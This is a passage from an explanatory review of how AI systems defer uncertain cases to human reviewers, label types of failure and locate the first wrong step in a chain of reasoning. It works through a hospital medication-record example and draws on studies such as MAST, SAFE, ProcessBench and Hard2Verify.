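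The comparison between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 depends heavily on that assumption. When Chatrath and colleagues changed it and chose the thresholds again, the share of cases sent to review at the 76% target became:

| Assumed reviewer success | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

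With perfect reviewers, the two systems need almost the same amount of review. With reviewers who are right 80% of the time, GPT-5.4 needs 27 percentage points more review than the other system. A good confidence score therefore helps a hospital most when its reviewers make mistakes.

The amount of review needed also depends on what counts as success. In 21.9% of all runs, the agent's investigation had a serious flaw, though the verdict was sometimes still right. When Chatrath and colleagues counted flawed runs as failures, the average review burden across all systems and targets rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. At the 76% target, the review burdens for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were 46.9% and 41.6%, a much smaller gap. The accompanying text describes both systems as undeployable under this standard, but the detailed results show that both qualified.

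They also tried a cruder rule that sends every "indeterminate" verdict to a reviewer, however confident the agent is, and applies the threshold only to "yes" and "no". On average, this rule needed slightly less review than the threshold alone (48.9% against 53.0%), although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. Indeterminate verdicts were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for definite ones, so a decision layer could probably do better by using the type of answer as well as the confidence score.

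### How people perform on deferred cases

Reviewers' past accuracy is the easiest estimate of h to obtain, but it can be far too high. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied the task of saying whether an animal is present in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Individual volunteers were right about 96% of the time in the historical data. The researchers then gave 198 people recruited online 80 photographs that an AI model had deferred. With no information about the model, these people were right 58.4% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

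The two figures come from different people, and the researchers chose the photographs so that the model was wrong on exactly half, which made the set harder than the full set of deferred images. Even so, a drop this large would seriously undermine the hospital's plans. With c = 0.7 and a = 0.9, lowering h from 0.96 to 0.60 reduces reliability from 0.92 to 0.81.

People also tended to make mistakes on the same photographs as the model. When they couldn't see its prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs it had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had misclassified. Zellinger and Thomson warn of the same problem in mathematics, and suggest testing prospective reviewers only on the kinds of questions that are hard for the model.

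Bondi and colleagues also varied what the participants saw. Accuracy was highest, at 61.9%, when participants were told that the model had deferred but not what it had predicted. Perhaps they concentrated harder because they expected a difficult picture. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy overall. When people saw only the prediction, their accuracy on photographs the model had misclassified fell by 8.7 percentage points, to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. On photographs it had classified correctly, their accuracy rose by only 5.1 points, because people already got most of those right without seeing the prediction.

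This suggests that the pharmacist should be told that the system deferred the case, but not shown the model's answer, "warfarin". However, Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result will hold for other datasets, uses of AI or levels of expertise. A later study of clinicians also found that a deferral can itself cause errors.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, described in written cases. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and each condition has its own treatment. The clinicians handled three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw the AI's predictions for all three conditions. For the other group, the system withheld every wrong prediction, along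 with a few right ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. These are the results for the decisions on which the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld:

| What clinicians saw | Decisions that were right | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's predictions, nearly all wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

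Withholding the predictions removed almost all of the extra unneeded treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Simulations of deferral usually assume that people do as well on deferred cases as they would with no AI. Under that assumption, h would be 0.62 here, but the clinicians achieved 0.55. The drop in overall accuracy was not statistically significant, while the rise in missed treatments was. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreating these patients may be more harmful than overtreating them.

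Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though all of them had ticked a box to confirm that it didn't mean this. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions. The study can't separate these two explanations, because it had no group of clinicians for whom the system withheld predictions without telling them. Tiredness may also have played a part, because the cases without AI always came first. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 among those who had, although the study was too small to test that difference properly.

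The two experiments are compatible. The wildlife task had one yes-or-no question, so a deferral left nothing else on the screen to rely on. A pharmacist who sees a hospital form with most fields filled in and one left blank is in much the same position as the clinicians. A safer label for the blank field might be "not assessed: please check for a blood thinner", though neither study tested wording like this.

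Human review may not help even when the reviewer and the AI are both competent. Chatrath and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

The wildlife and clinical models were not language models. A language model can give the reviewer a fluent explanation along with its answer. If it misreads "holding" warfarin as continuing it and explains that the patient still takes the drug, a pharmacist might spot the mistake at once or might be persuaded by the explanation. The hospital should therefore measure h on deferred records, with pharmacists using the screen they will have on the ward, and keep measuring h once the system is in use.

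## How are types of failure defined and labelled?

Sending a case to a pharmacist is wasteful if a database search would have settled it. When the hospital's system has low confidence in "warfarin", the score doesn't show whether the form is unclear, a page is missing or the model can't interpret a note. A *failure type* is a category assigned to an error, or to the reason one is likely, so that someone can choose what to do about it. At the hospital, the choices might look like this:

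| Cause of the trouble | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | The form doesn't specify whether it wants the drug at admission or at discharge | Ask a clarifying question |
| Missing evidence that exists elsewhere | The medication pages are in another database | Search |
| Evidence the model can't interpret | The record uses a local drug abbreviation | Defer to a pharmacist |
| No evidence anywhere | Nobody ever recorded the patient's drugs | Abstain |
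| Unreadable output | The model writes a sentence where the form needs a code | Have the model rewrite it |

The last row can matter a lot. *MASLab* (2025) examined the failures of AgentVerse, a multi-agent system. On a set of competition maths problems, badly formatted output caused 57% of the failures and wrong answers caused 43%. Having a human expert correct the formatting would be expensive.

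Longer reasoning may not fix every type of error. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to classify the errors among 8,230 answers to visual questions by cause. Answers with reasoning errors tended to have long chains of steps. When the model had misperceived the image or lacked a fact, the chains were about as long as those for correct answers, and the error usually came early. The paper conjectures that longer reasoning wouldn't fix these two types, but doesn't test this.

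### Does matching the action to the failure help?

In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) trained a second model, the verifier, to check each reasoning step against supplied passages and label the faulty steps. In one experiment, they removed a necessary passage from every question and added a "missing evidence" label that triggers a search. Average accuracy across three models rose from 44.9% without the search to 85.8% with it, so the verifier could evidently write useful search queries. But because every question lacked a necessary passage, a system that always searched might have done just as well.

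In SAFE's main experiments, the instruction that came with a label mattered more than the explanation. Llama 3.1 8B reached 77.9% accuracy when the verifier only explained the error, and 85.4% when it gave the next action, with or without an explanation.

A repair that helps with one type of failure can make another worse. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote an agent's tool definitions in different but equivalent ways. When they merged all the tools for a subject into one, agents mostly failed by making calls that the software rejected. Forcing the first call to be valid raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 36% to 65%. When they spread each action over several calls, agents mostly failed by breaking the sequence, and the same repair lowered the success rate from 28% to 17%.

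In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used failure labels to guide repairs to a multi-agent system and reported improvements of 9.4% and 15.6%. A developer might have found the same repairs by reading the logs without the labels.

None of these experiments tested, on a mixed batch of failures, whether giving each type its own action works better than using one default action for all. The hospital could run that test on its own records. For now, its table is a sensible plan with only partial support.

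### Why a question can't be answered

Some schemes, such as the six kinds of question in AbstentionBench, classify the question and its evidence before the model answers. Kwon and colleagues found other problems in three popular question sets where each answer requires facts from several passages. Their automatic check found no supported path to the answer for 3% to 14% of the questions, depending on the set.

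One question asks where the composer Erich Wolfgang Korngold died, but the passages give only the year. Another confuses the painter Lorenzo Costa the Elder with his grandson of the same name. In a third, the passage describes a film director as Palestinian, while the answer key gives "Lebanon". A model that followed the passage would be marked wrong, and repairing the model would not help. The check also flagged some questions that were not faulty.

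The right label also depends on which sources the system can use. A search would find Korngold's place of death, which is missing from the passages, but no search would find how many letters Shakespeare wrote.

### What went wrong in the reasoning

Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu (2026), in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, sort whole answers into six categories, including one for right answers with inadequate reasoning:

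| Category | Answer | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | Right | Complete and sound |
| Hollow convergence | Right | Incomplete or impossible to check |
| Premise hijacking | Wrong | Sound, but starts from a false assumption |
| Shortcut collapse | Wrong | Skips necessary steps or makes an unjustified leap |
| Overcounting | Wrong | Reaches the right result, then continues unnecessarily |
| Confidence snowballing | Wrong | Carries one early error through otherwise sound steps |

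If the hospital's model misreads "holding" as "continuing" and reasons correctly from there to "warfarin", the error is confidence snowballing.

Such labels can reveal changes that accuracy alone does not show. Oladri and colleagues studied quantization, which stores a network's numbers less precisely to save memory. Four-bit storage lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B by at most 2.4 percentage points on any of the four tests, but the share of wrong answers labelled shortcut collapse rose from 44% to 78%. A hospital that had built its checks around other kinds of error might not notice that those checks had become less useful.

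The paper's own examples show how easy it is to mislabel a failure. To illustrate shortcut collapse, it marks 150 miles as a wrong answer for a car that travels at 60 mph for 2.5 hours, but 150 miles is correct. The answer in its example of confidence snowballing is also correct.

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) classifies failures along two axes. The first is the kind of reasoning, which can be embodied (about the physical world), informal (intuitive and social) or formal (logic, maths and code). The second is the kind of failure, which can be fundamental to how models are built and trained, limited to a particular application, or a lack of robustness, meaning that small changes to a question change the result. A failure can be of more than one kind. Sensitivity to the order of information, for example, is both fundamental and a robustness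 problem. The scheme is useful for organising research, but the hospital couldn't detect a lack of robustness from one wrong answer. It would have to vary the question and ask again.

In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) classify failures by when they become detectable. For each pairing of a model with a question set, they trained a simple classifier to predict wrong answers from token probabilities, using either the opening of the reasoning or all of it. If the opening gave better predictions, they labelled the pairing *committed failure* (14 pairings), in which the model settles early on a wrong path. If the full reasoning gave better predictions, they labelled it *persistent uncertainty* (9 pairings).

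The distinction affects which confidence score to use, because disagreement between sampled answers can reveal persistent uncertainty but not an error the model repeats every time.

The evidence for two distinct processes is weaker than it appears. Thoria and colleagues count 20 of the 23 pairings as matching their predictions, but 14 of those matches largely follow from the definition of committed failure. The average advantage of the opening was also only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The label describes a model on a whole question set, so it can't determine what to do with one patient's record.

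*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) defines premature commitment for single answers to multiple-choice questions. It scores every option at five points in the reasoning and applies the label to an error if the wrong option takes the lead by the midpoint and keeps it. Of the errors made by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, 33.8% met this definition.

### What went wrong in an agent's run

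Cemri and colleagues built MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from the logs of seven multi-agent frameworks. It has 14 failure modes in three categories: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the work. Suppose one hospital agent reads the record and another checks the form. It would be misalignment if the first agent didn't tell the second that pages were missing, and inadequate checking if the second approved "warfarin" without opening the record.

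New failures don't always fit MAST. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses MAST to classify three failures of agent teams that were estimating probabilities. In one, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view, which fits under misalignment. In another, later agents didn't check whether the earlier evidence had any substance, which fits under checking. In the third, the agents moved towards a midpoint between their estimates, and no single MAST mode described this cleanly.

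### One wrong answer under two schemes

For one question in Kwon and colleagues' tests, a model had to say which of two films had the director who died earlier. The model looked up when each director died, correctly worked out that Chester Withey died first, and answered "Chester Withey" instead of naming his film, *Her Honor, the Governor*.

SAFE labels the first step "premature attribution", because the model gave Withey's date of death before establishing that he had directed one of the films. Oladri and colleagues' scheme would probably class the answer as a "shortcut collapse", since the model never linked the directors to their films. The label "confidence snowballing" would also be defensible, because Kwon and colleagues trace the wrong answer to that early omission.

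SAFE's label leads to a specific repair, which is to state who directed the film before going on. "Shortcut collapse" suggests only that the model should write out more steps. Neither label covers the most obvious fault, that the model named a person when the question asked for a film. A simple check on the answer's type would have caught it.

### People, rules and judges

Human annotators can recognise a failure that nobody anticipated, but they read long logs slowly. Language model judges are much faster. Oladri and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to label 30,000 answers, while people labelled 300.

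Rules are the most consistent method, because the same log always gets the same label. Liu, Tan and colleagues wrote rules for seven failure modes. For example, a run that reaches the limit on turns is a "livelock", and one that carries out too few actions without any rejected calls is "under-execution". If several rules apply, the run gets the label of the first one on the list. A run in which the agent keeps making rejected calls until it runs out of turns is therefore labelled a livelock, although the rejected calls may be what needs fixing.

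SAFE's verifier also checks for errors in a fixed order and reports only the first one it finds. For an ordinary reasoning step, it checks whether the step is useful before checking whether it is true. Suppose that, of 100 faulty steps, 50 are useless but true, 30 are useful but false, and 20 are both useless and false. The verifier would label 70 steps useless and 30 false. If it checked truth first, it would label 50 useless and 50 false.

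This affects one of SAFE's main findings. Kwon and colleagues report that 64.1% of the errors their verifier detected were procedural, such as repetition or straying off topic, and conclude that many failures come from badly structured reasoning, not only from missing knowledge. But checking usefulness first maximizes the share of errors labelled procedural, and the paper doesn't report how many of those steps were also false.

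The alternative is to allow several labels for one failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) does this because causes often interact. The hospital would lose less information this way, but it would still have to decide which cause to address first.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

If two people label the same failures independently, their rate of agreement shows how clear the categories are, though some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two pharmacists each label about 72% of the hospital's failures "missing evidence" and the other 28% "misreading". Even if they assigned the labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on about 60% of the cases (0.72² + 0.28²).

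Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

If the pharmacists agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.5, which is half of the possible improvement over chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

| Scheme | Who was compared | Agreement | Kappa |
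|---|---|---|---|
| Oladri and colleagues | Two people, 300 answers | 93% | 0.91 |
| Oladri and colleagues | Two judge passes, 600 answers | 71% | – |
| MAST | Human experts, after three rounds | – | 0.88 |
| MAST | Judge and people, with examples in the prompt | 94% | 0.77 |
| MAST | Judge and people, without examples | 89% | 0.58 |

The 94% agreement for MAST corresponds to a kappa of 0.77, while the 93% agreement between the two people in Oladri and colleagues' study corresponds to a kappa of 0.91. The kappas differ more than the percentages because kappa corrects for chance agreement, which the figures imply is about 74% for MAST and only about 26% for the other study. Chance agreement is probably high for MAST because most of its 14 modes are absent from most runs.

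Experts labelling failures with MAST reached a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.88, but on only 15 logs and after three rounds of labelling. Kappa was 0.79 on two systems that were not used to build the scheme, which is a better guide to the agreement a hospital could expect on a new system.

Judges may apply a scheme unreliably even when people agree on how to use it. Oladri and colleagues' annotators agreed on the category of every wrong answer. They disagreed on 21 answers, always about whether a right answer had enough reasoning behind it. The two judge passes agreed on about 55% of the wrong answers. Agreement was 81% for shortcut collapse, 39% for premise hijacking, 8% for overcounting and zero for the 36 cases of confidence snowballing. The rise in shortcut collapse after quantization is therefore fairly credible, but the paper's finding that confidence snowballing almost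 disappeared is not secure.

### An audit with no human labels

Liu, Tan and colleagues checked their rules by having three language models label 150 failed runs. The models did not see the automatic labels, the names of the agent's model and tool layout, or the software's warning flags. At least two of the three models chose the same label for 88% of the runs.

That is less impressive than it looks, because the labelling models used only five of the seven modes. If each of the three models had picked one of those five at random, at least two would have agreed on 52% of the runs (all three would have differed on 5 × 4 × 3 out of 125, or 48%).

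None of the models chose the other two modes, "transaction handle" (a broken sequence of calls) and "rejected and stuck", although the rules had assigned them to 45 of the 150 runs. Both modes depend on the flags that had been removed, so the models lacked the information needed to identify them. Any majority label for those 45 runs therefore had to differ from the rules' label, and this difference doesn't show that the rules were wrong.

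The automatic label matched the majority label in 77% of the runs that the rules had assigned to the other five modes and that had a majority label. There were at most 105 such runs, so the audit confirmed the automatic label for at most 81 of the original 150, or 54%.

An audit like this can show whether other labellers reach the same result from the same log, and which categories depend on information they don't have. Labels can still be wrong when the labellers agree, because language models may share a misunderstanding. When a rule and the majority disagree, the audit doesn't show which is wrong. Liu, Tan and colleagues describe it as an audit against model proxies, "not human validation", and use the labels only to compare overall patterns of failure.

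Even those comparisons could be misleading if the rules make more mistakes on some tool layouts than on others. Having annotators label a random sample from each layout would test this, provided they could see the flags. The hospital would need the same kind of check before using a failure label to decide whether to send a record to a search or to a pharmacist.

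## Can the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning be found?

A failure label such as "misreading" shows the pharmacist what to look for, but not which of twenty reasoning steps to check. Several methods can find the first wrong step, often successfully on school and competition maths, but they do much worse on hard proofs. They can also identify the right step without correctly explaining the error.

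### A mistake at step 3

Suppose a ward has 5 boxes of 28 tablets, and three patients each need 2 tablets a day for 14 days. A model has to work out what the leftover tablets are worth at $0.50 each, and writes:

1. The ward has 5 × 28 = 140 tablets.
2. Each patient needs 2 × 14 = 28 tablets.
3. Three patients need 3 × 28 = 74 tablets.
4. That leaves 140 − 74 = 66 tablets.
5. They are worth 66 × $0.50 = $33.

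Three patients need 84 tablets, so the right answer is $28. The first faulty step is step 3. A checker should name that step, or report "no error" if the whole solution is sound.

Steps 4 and 5 are hard to grade because their arithmetic is right but the numbers they use are wrong. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, avoid the problem by asking only for the earliest error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels the solution up to each step, rather than the step alone, so everything from step 3 onwards counts as wrong. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, similarly mark any step that depends on an earlier mistake as incorrect.

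The first error is also the most useful one to find for repairing the solution, because the model can keep steps 1 and 2 and rewrite the rest. If the checker flags step 4 instead, the rewrite starts from 74 tablets and will probably end at $33 again.

### Process reward models

A process reward model is trained to score every step of a solution. To locate the first error, software picks the first step that scores below a threshold. Developers also use the scores as rewards in training, or to choose between possible next steps while another model solves a problem.

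The training usually needs steps labelled as right or wrong. People can supply the labels, but this takes a lot of skilled work. They did so for PRM800K, a dataset of model-written maths solutions that Lightman and colleagues released in 2023.

Math-Shepherd, a method from 2024, instead labels each step using completions generated by a model. Software cuts the solution off after each step and has the model finish it several times. In the tablet problem, 7 of 8 completions might reach the correct answer of $28 when they start after step 2, but only 1 of 8 when they start after step 3. The drop marks step 3 as faulty. In the one successful completion, the model may have corrected the error.

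Continuations measure whether a step can still lead to the right answer, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is right. With a stronger model, 6 of 8 continuations might correct the slip in step 3, and that step would then look almost as good as step 2. Zheng and colleagues add that the labels depend on the model that writes the continuations, and that a continuation can reach the right answer through wrong steps. Eight continuations are also a small sample, so a drop from 5 successes to 3 could easily be chance.

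### Judges that read the whole solution

A language model used as a judge needs no special training for this task. Its prompt contains the problem, the numbered steps and an instruction to give the number of the first wrong step. The judge can also write out its own checks before it answers, which early process reward models could not do.

In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a solution equated cos θ with cos(180° − θ). The judge model, QwQ-32B-Preview, tested this with θ = 30°, found that the two sides had opposite signs, and correctly identified the first wrong step.

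Newer process reward models also write an analysis before they score a step, so the two methods have become more alike. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, also give their model the later steps and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. The model checks whether a step is valid in itself, fits the earlier steps, is used sensibly by later ones and still helps answer the question. In their analysis, a checker without the later steps put the error in the wrong place in 37.6% of cases. Adding those steps cut this to 15.7%, largely because the checker stopped treating exploratory detours as errors.

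### Confidence in single steps

Confidence methods look for the step where the model was least sure, without checking the mathematics. For one version, in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled 20 solutions per question and gave high confidence to steps that recur in solutions with right answers. They checked 50 wrong solutions from each of two models by hand. For Phi-4-reasoning, the step with the lowest confidence matched the one a person had identified as wrong in 30 of the 50 solutions. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, it matched in 40.

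The method needs only the text, so it would work with a rented model. But someone has to know which sampled answers are right, at least while building the system. When Liu, Chen and colleagues treated the majority answer as correct instead, two models' scores ranked steps almost as well as before. The AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.57 for Llama 3.1 8B, whose majority answers were much less reliable. If the hospital's model misreads "holding" in all 20 samples, their agreement won't reveal the error.

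The other version disturbs the input. A network turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before the first layer. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shifts these numbers very slightly and measures how much the probability of each token the model writes changes.

Their example is a puzzle about footballers who swap positions. Claire trades places with the right midfielder, but a Llama model wrote that she was now *left* midfielder. It had given "left" a probability of 0.77, so a check of token probabilities would probably have missed the error. The harmless word "At", which opened a later sentence, had a probability of only 0.25 because "After" or "Now" would have worked as well. The disturbance lowered the probability of "left" to 0.70 and barely changed that of "At".

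Wen, Wang and colleagues tested the method on flawed maths and logic solutions from three small models. The most sensitive fifth of the steps included the first wrong one in 50% to 59% of solutions. Choosing the steps with the least probable tokens found it in 28% to 50%, and choosing steps at random would find it in about 20%. If the hospital's model writes twenty steps, the pharmacist could read four of them and have a little better than an even chance of seeing the first mistake. Even if those four steps are correct, there could still be a mistake in the other sixteen. The method requires access to the model's neural network.

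### ProcessBench scores, then and now

ProcessBench, from December 2024, is the standard test of locating the first error. It has 3,400 solutions to maths problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and experts with doctoral-level training marked the earliest error in each. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three experts agreed, and discarded about 30% of the candidates. The test therefore leaves out many cases where the error's location is debatable.

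The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies. One is the share of faulty solutions in which the checker names the right step, and the other is the share of sound solutions that it passes. If they are 0.6 and 0.9, the score is

2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.72.

A checker that passes everything gets 1 on sound solutions and 0 on faulty ones, so its score is 0. An ordinary average would be 0.5.

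These are average scores over the four problem sets, as percentages:

| Checker | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Judge | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Process reward model | 78.3 |
| GPRM-14B | Process reward model | 75.8 |
| GenPRM-7B | Process reward model | 74.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Judge | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 61.9 |
| Zheng and colleagues' model, trained on PRM800K | Process reward model | 56.5 |
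| Math-Shepherd-7B | Process reward model | 31.5 |

In 2024, the best judges clearly beat the process reward models. The best process reward model, which Zheng and colleagues had trained on human labels, scored 56.5. That finding no longer holds, since several later process reward models score higher than GPT-4o and QwQ-32B-Preview did.

GPRM-14B, from November 2026, is the newest entry. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues report that it leads strong baselines by 5.4 points, but in their own results it beats the smaller GenPRM-7B by only 1.5. It also scores below the 78.3 that Pandit and colleagues give for the much larger Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. The highest score in the table is still o1-mini's, from 2024. However, the GPRM comparison includes none of the leading general models of 2026, which are far better at mathematics than o1-mini and would probably score higher as judges.

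Step labels still matter. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a new training method beat ordinary supervised training in the same set-up, but a Qwen process reward model with large-scale step supervision did best overall. A model trained on automatically guessed step labels scored very low. Methods other than completions can also produce labels with little compute. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports better ProcessBench scores with labels based on how much a step moves the model towards the right answer.

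A checker that scores well on ProcessBench can score far lower on the hardest problems. For Hard2Verify, experts spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The problems came from recent olympiads and similar contests, and most asked for a proof or another open-ended answer. On the same kind of score, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. The weaker checkers accepted nearly every step as correct. GPT-5 scored highest at 69.7, compared with 52.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those models date from 2025, so today's leading models may well do better.

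Knowing the right answer seems to help little in finding the error. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, tested four smaller commercial and open models on PRMBench, where another model had planted errors in sound solutions. The models found the first error in 58% to 66% of cases without the answer and in 59% to 67% with it. The reason may be that the checker still has to go through the steps. In the tablet problem, knowing that the answer is $28 shows that $33 is wrong, but not where the error is.

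A full worked solution may be more useful. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model write critiques to use as training data. The model tended to approve wrong solutions, so they gave it a correct solution to study first. After training, the model was better at identifying errors than the original, even without a correct solution to study.

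### Where reasoning first goes wrong

If most errors came early, a checker could concentrate on the opening steps. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that over 85% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's failures on competition maths began in the first 30% of its reasoning. They used Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks, to label the reasoning. The model's uncertainty about the next token also rose sharply where the failures began.

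The 85% figure partly reflects how long the model continued after its first error. A mistake at step 12 is 60% of the way through a 20-step solution but 20% of the way through a 60-step one. Wrong solutions in this study were much longer than right ones, and most of the extra length came after the first error.

Other collections show a less extreme pattern. In ProcessBench, many errors on the two easier problem sets fall in the first four steps, but those solutions average only five to seven steps. Pandit and colleagues found that errors in olympiad solutions tended to appear in the middle, after a few sound steps. Checking only the first 30% would therefore be risky with any model other than the one Zhu and colleagues studied.

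A model can recover from some early failures if it restarts from the last valid step. Zhu and colleagues had the model continue from that step several times, and in more than 20% of the failed solutions, at least one continuation reached the right answer. The model was able to solve those problems but had made a mistake along the way. In the rest, no continuation they tried succeeded, so knowing where to restart wouldn't have been enough.

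### Can a model find its own mistakes?

Research from 2023 and 2024 found that language models struggled to find and correct their own reasoning errors without help. Tyen and colleagues found that models could often correct an error once someone showed them where it was, but couldn't find it themselves. Huang and colleagues found that models often made their answers worse when they tried to correct themselves without outside feedback.

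In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) suspected that the format of the reasoning was part of the problem. They had eight models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, write one self-contained thought at a time. When an answer was wrong, the model had to identify the first faulty thought. The software then deleted that thought and everything after it, and the model continued from there.

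A restart is clean if the remaining text contains no error. When the reasoning was split into numbered thoughts, 36% to 90% of restarts were clean, depending on the model. When the same reasoning was one continuous text and the model had to quote the faulty passage, 17% to 67% were clean. Larger models were generally more precise.

A model could get a clean restart every time by always naming the first thought, so this measure rewards excessive caution. The larger models didn't do that, and their guesses clustered around the reference location. But the reference location came from three Claude models, not from people, and all three agreed on it in 68% of cases.

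Restarts without the error led to a right answer 2.7 times as often as restarts that kept it. This fits the idea that a leftover error makes the second attempt more likely to fail, though a model may also find errors more easily on problems it can solve.

Samanta and colleagues report gains of 15% to 31% from self-correction when an outside check told the model whether its answer was wrong. Repeated attempts would have brought some of that gain anyway, because the process stops as soon as an answer is right. The comparison between formats is more informative because both had the same check, and the models corrected 34% more wrong solutions with separate thoughts than with continuous text.

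Without the outside check, a model has to decide for itself whether its answer needs correcting. On average, the models then fixed 10.8% of the answers that were wrong at first and spoiled 3.9% of those that were right. Whether this helps depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. If a is its initial accuracy, self-correction raises accuracy only when

10.8 × (1 − a) > 3.9 × a, which means a < 0.73.

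At those average rates, rechecking would raise the accuracy of a model that is right 60% of the time by about 2 percentage points, and lower the accuracy of one that is right 90% of the time by about 2.4. The rates vary between models, but a hospital whose model is usually right should be wary of asking it to recheck every answer.

### When the step is right but the explanation is wrong

A judge can name the right step without understanding the mistake. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a judge correctly picked step 2 of a problem about handshakes, but misunderstood the mathematics and gave the corrected answer as 22 instead of 12. A model that used this critique to repair its solution would revise the right step and still get the wrong answer.

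Tang and colleagues therefore made the test stricter by requiring the judge to name the error and supply a correction that reached the right answer. They made it more lenient in another way by accepting the step just before or after the marked one, because an error can reasonably belong to either of two neighbouring steps.

Under these stricter rules, o1-mini's score fell from 93.2 to 88.0 on school maths problems and from 82.4 to 38.6 on Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sets. A judge may identify exactly what is wrong with a step and still be unable to solve an olympiad problem, so the error locations that no longer counted were not necessarily all lucky guesses. But the stricter score is more relevant to a hospital that wants the judge to repair its model's reasoning.

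A right answer can also rest on a wrong step. Among ProcessBench solutions with right final answers, the share containing an error was 3.5% for school maths, 18.8% for the MATH set, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Checking only the final answer would pass all of these solutions. If the hospital's model names the right drug because it misread one note and overlooked another, the form will be correct, but the explanation could mislead the next doctor who reads it.

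### Does locating the step help with correction or abstention?

Locating the faulty step helps models correct their answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave models a second try at questions that required several facts and that the models had answered incorrectly. They tested each model with two kinds of feedback. In one case, they told the model only that its answer was wrong. In the other, they also showed it its earlier reasoning and which steps had low confidence. The extra information raised the share of successful corrections by up to 13.5%.

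Wen, Wang and colleagues tested correction with a much stronger model as the inspector. GPT-5.6 examined the flagged steps in doubtful solutions and suggested changes, and the original model then revised its answer. These are some of the accuracy figures when GPT-5.6 looked at a tenth of the steps:

| Model and subject | Majority vote, no inspection | Steps with the least probable tokens | Steps most sensitive to disturbance |
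|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, precalculus | 43% | 43% | 51% |
| Qwen, precalculus | 69% | 71% | 78% |
| Llama, counting and probability | 57% | 60% | 70% |
| Qwen, counting and probability | 82% | 85% | 88% |

The gains over the majority vote depend partly on GPT-5.6's knowledge. Comparing the last two columns is a better test of how well each method locates the faulty step, because GPT-5.6 inspected different steps in each. Better location added 3 to 10 percentage points in this comparison. Each figure comes from only 100 questions, so the smallest differences could be chance. For Llama on precalculus, the advantage disappeared when GPT-5.6 inspected a fifth of the steps, and both methods reached 54%.

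None of these studies tests whether knowing where the first error is helps a system decide which answers to withhold. Liu, Chen and colleagues report accuracy after discarding the least confident fifth of steps, but they don't discard whole answers. A proper test would use the lowest step score in each solution as its confidence score and compare this with a score for the whole answer at matched coverage.

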